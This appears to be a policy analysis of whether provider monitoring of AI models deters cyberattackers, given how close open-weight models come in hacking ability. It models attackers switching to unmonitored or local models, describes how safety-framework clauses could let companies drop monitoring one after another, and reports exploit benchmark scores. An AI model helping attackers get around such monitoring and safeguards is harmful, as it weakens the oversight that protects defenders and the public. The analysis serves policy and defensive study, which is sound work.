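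Applicants have also had to give up some privacy to be admitted. An earlier version of the rules required them to let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form, states that organizations with zero-retention agreements are not currently eligible. A company that handles secret material may therefore have to choose between privacy and fewer refusals, unless it uses a local model to get both.

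OpenAI began its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. It later announced it was expanding the program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members could use a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work and could examine compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI still forbids members to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. In August, the company began supplying its models to more defenders through security firms they already used, as it announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

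Both companies still need monitoring with these programs in place. An attacker can do more damage with a vetted account than with an ordinary one, so vetted accounts would be better targets for the thieves who already steal and resell access.

### What changes when the gap is small

Honest users who are refused can also switch models, so a smaller gap reduces both the cost of wrongful refusals and the harm that monitoring prevents, though not necessarily equally. In the earlier example with 100 attackers, 80% of those blocked switch. Suppose that the formula for attackers also applies to honest users, and that wrongful refusals would cost them $2 million if they had no substitute.

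| | Large gap (g = 0.9) | Small gap (g = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $4.6 million | $1.4 million |
| Cost to honest users if 30% of them switch | $1.94 million | $1.46 million |
| Cost to honest users if 80% of them switch | $1.84 million | $0.56 million |

Monitoring is clearly worthwhile in either case when the gap is large, even if the provider learns nothing from it. When the gap is small and honest users seldom switch, monitoring does $60,000 more harm than good unless what the provider learns is worth at least that much. One warning to a company under attack could be worth far more. But the provider can't count on such discoveries, because a small gap also makes it easier for attackers to leave before the provider sees anything.

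Better filters and vetted access are a more reliable way to keep monitoring worthwhile. If they halved the cost to legitimate users without letting more attackers through, the $60,000 loss would become a gain of $670,000.

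## Can policy keep monitoring worthwhile?

Better filters and vetted access make monitoring less of a burden on honest users. Companies and governments can also try to make monitoring prevent more harm, either by keeping substitutes worse than the hosted model (a larger gap, g) or by making substitutes harder to get (less switching, s). Most of the measures below aim to keep the gap large. Where the gap is already small, reducing switching would prevent more harm.

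### When a rival has no safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out the safeguards a model needs, and all three frameworks make some allowance for what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

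In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024), Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Version 3 (February 2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

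The clauses are based on marginal risk, since monitoring prevents no harm if every blocked attacker switches to an equally good model. But many attackers don't switch. In the earlier example with a small gap, monitoring prevents $4.1 million of harm if only a fifth of blocked attackers switch. A company that stopped monitoring because a rival's model was nearly as good would allow all of that harm.

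The clauses could also lead companies to stop monitoring one after another. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models and one stops monitoring. The second can cite the first to justify stopping too, and the third can cite both. Each can truthfully say that it added little risk, since attackers could already use an unmonitored model. But after all three stop, none of them refuses the opportunist who would have given up after one refusal.

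Open-weight developers make the reverse argument. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, recommends the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. Moonshot defended the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. A closed developer can therefore relax its safeguards because open-weight models have caught up, while an open-weight developer can publish because closed models are ahead. Neither has to decide whether the total risk is acceptable. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this process, but its standard still depends on the rival's.

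### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of open-weight models can leave dangerous material out of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot did this. The company noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

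It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
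| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal erased 9.5 of the 57 points Moonshot had gained since Kimi K3, about a sixth. An attacker could make up for that loss by trying more times. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the released model would succeed 43% of the time on a single attempt and the version without the removal 54%. Five attempts with the released model would then be more likely to produce a success than three with the other version. But some flaws are probably beyond the released model however often it tries, and the removal matters more to an attacker who needs one of those.

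The DeepSeek result reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) halves the benefit again. Attackers can use DeepSeek's open-weight model instead, so Moonshot's restraint lowered the best available open-weight score from 90.5% to 85.7%, not to 81%. One developer can widen the gap only as far as the next-best open-weight model allows.

Filtering training data might work better in fields other than hacking. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, although one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that filtering out a whole scientific domain can give lasting protection, but leave open whether filtering can do the same for skills closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking. Breaking a program takes much of the same knowledge as repairing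 one. Z.ai reported a similar experience in its model card for GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

Filtering is at least hard to reverse. The framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI reports that models trained on filtered data from the start resist harmful retraining much better than models whose developers tried to fix them afterward. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. Moonshot also made its cuts late in training. K3.1 Pro is built on the same base model as Kimi K3, so it keeps whatever that base model had learned about security. A group with enough chips could try training it on the security tasks Moonshot left out.

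### How much did Z.ai's delay achieve?

Axios reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled settings. According to noze, Z.ai published the weights on August 25, about eleven days after the announcement and three days before its own deadline.

ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as the reason for delaying a release. Concordia works with Z.ai, so the researcher is not neutral, but nobody seems to have named an earlier case.

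Eleven days is very short compared with the 4.8 months that defenders need on average in Commey's baseline. At that rate, about 7% of them would finish putting protection in place within eleven days. For organizations that need only two weeks on average, the figure is 54%. Both figures are too high because they assume that all of these defenders could use the model from the first day, when only the selected partners could.

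Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These protect only Z.ai's own service, and by September 2, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the ongoing requirement at OpenAI and Anthropic that organizations register to use their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

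A longer delay would help more, but if Z.ai delayed alone, it could lose customers to Moonshot or DeepSeek in the meantime. Attackers could also switch once either company published an equally good model.

### Limits on distillation and chips

Governments can try to widen the gap by making it harder to build strong open-weight models. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for two such limits. One is to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not past them. The other is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling.

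Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes a US official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors.

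Monitoring may have limited what other developers could copy by training on a hosted model's answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading American models at building exploits, and The Decoder discusses the possibility that Anthropic's classifiers had kept hacking material out of the answers Moonshot allegedly collected from Anthropic's models. If so, blocking a dangerous request keeps the answer out of a future open-weight model's training data as well as away from the attacker.

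That benefit may not last long. Three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model scored 81% on the company's exploit test, up from 33%, even with the security data removed. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, after Z.ai trained it on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. Distillation may have contributed in both cases, but developers can evidently teach a model to hack by training it on enough programming tasks.

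Practice takes computing power, so limits on chips would slow it, along with every other kind of training, whether or not a developer copies anyone. But the White House has also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, so developers may be getting around the existing limits. Chip limits also do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. Z.ai has published instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Ascend chips, a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, according to noze.

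If stricter limits lengthened the lag from four months to six and attackers had no earlier source, the share of defenders who finished in time would rise from 57% to 71% at Commey's baseline rate. That would be a substantial gain, but nobody has shown that any available policy would add two months.

China could affect the gap more directly, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, they could prevent the publication of some of the models most capable of hacking. The effect on general-purpose models might be small if the rules covered only finished hacking tools.

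### Testing before release

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before public release so it could examine them. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But that same month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

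Such a test matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them, but a voluntary American framework can't make Moonshot or Z.ai wait.

A rule that delays only American models also shortens their lead. On December 3, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind them. If every American release had come 30 days later and nothing else had changed, the lag would have been 63 days. Attackers would have gained nothing from the delay, but defenders would have lost a month of preparation unless they could use the models during the test period.

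Amodei wants testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to cover hacking, biological weapons and models that act against their users' intentions. He says the requirement would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, because preventing their spread is in its interest too. The main objection is that no such agreement exists, and even if one did, a single country outside it could publish model weights for everyone.

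### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

Governments could require companies that host open-weight models to check for misuse and ban the people responsible, since many blocked attackers would probably try another hosted service first.

In the earlier example with a small gap, a provider blocks 50 attackers, 40 of them switch, and monitoring prevents $1.4 million of harm. Suppose 30 of the 40 go to a host, and a new duty leads hosts to stop half of them. If all 15 give up, the harm prevented rises to $2.75 million. If 12 of them set up a local model instead, it rises only to $1.67 million. The value of the duty depends on how many attackers will pay a host but won't run a model themselves.

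Some developers already set conditions in their licenses. GLM-5.3's license requires companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai if they and their affiliates take in more than $10 billion a year. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's license requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. These conditions mostly affect big companies. An attacker would prefer a small host that advertises unrestricted models, and GLM-5.3's license does not require small hosts to pass the review.

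A law could cover small hosts too, but those hosts could move abroad. Honest customers would also lose some privacy under such a law, especially if hosts had to store requests to look for patterns.

Cloud companies that rent out chips can't normally see prompts, but governments could make them verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run a leading model. Kimi K3 needs at least ten H200 chips, so a threshold of eight would cover it. The threshold would have to fall as smaller models improved, and the rule would eventually cover many ordinary businesses.

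### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). He shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Microsoft, more than 270 organizations eventually signed it.

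The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. It opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Closed models can also fail or leak without outsiders noticing, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many independent researchers can find a model's faults and develop safeguards. The signatories also defend distillation as a common technique and want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

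Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. Such a ban could even do harm by denying defenders models that attackers could still use. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to analyze its July break-in.

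The two sides therefore agreed about the ban and much else, including the need for targeted measures against unlawful distillation. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. His main example was biology, where he feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while building defenses would take years.

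Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Fortune reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. That charge fits mandatory testing better than it fits the ban, which Amodei opposed although it would have protected his company from competition. He also praised proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks earn money by hosting them.

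OpenAI signed the letter too. Three weeks later, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The two positions are consistent if a company opposes a general ban on open weights but worries about particular models.

### Guarding access or defending society

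A third group, which includes Toner and the Stimson Center, would put most of the effort into defense. Under the framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI, the decision to release a model also depends partly on society's ability to absorb harm, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once defenses improve.

The window formula gives a rough way to compare lengthening the lag with speeding up repairs. If attackers have no source before the open-weight release, the chance that defenders finish in time depends only on their speed multiplied by the lag. With a four-month lag and Commey's baseline speed, the chance is 57%. Doubling either the lag or the speed raises it to 81%. But faster repairs also help against the next model, whereas governments and developers would have to defend a longer lag at every release.

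None of the three positions is stated in terms of g and s, but each depends on assumptions about them.

| Position | What it must assume about the gap | What it must assume about switching |
|---|---|---|
| The open letter: avoid broad restrictions | Restrictions would not widen it much, or would set defenders back at least as far as attackers | The most harmful attackers would find another capable model anyway |
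| Amodei: limit chips and distillation, and test every capable model | Policy can keep it wide, or keep the most dangerous capabilities out of open weights | Enough attackers have no equally good alternative |
| Defense first | It will soon close for any particular capability | Determined attackers will switch, so their targets have to be ready |

The evidence favors different positions for different harms. Professional hackers readily switch to local models and defenders can repair software, which supports spending on defense. All three positions are harder to support for biological harms. If building a defense takes three years on average, only about one in ten would be ready after a four-month lag, so neither a somewhat longer lag nor somewhat faster preparation would help much. Amodei's position then holds only if the dangerous capability stays out of open weights for years, with China's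 cooperation. The letter's position holds only if such a capability never gives attackers a decisive advantage, or if restrictions could not have kept it from them.
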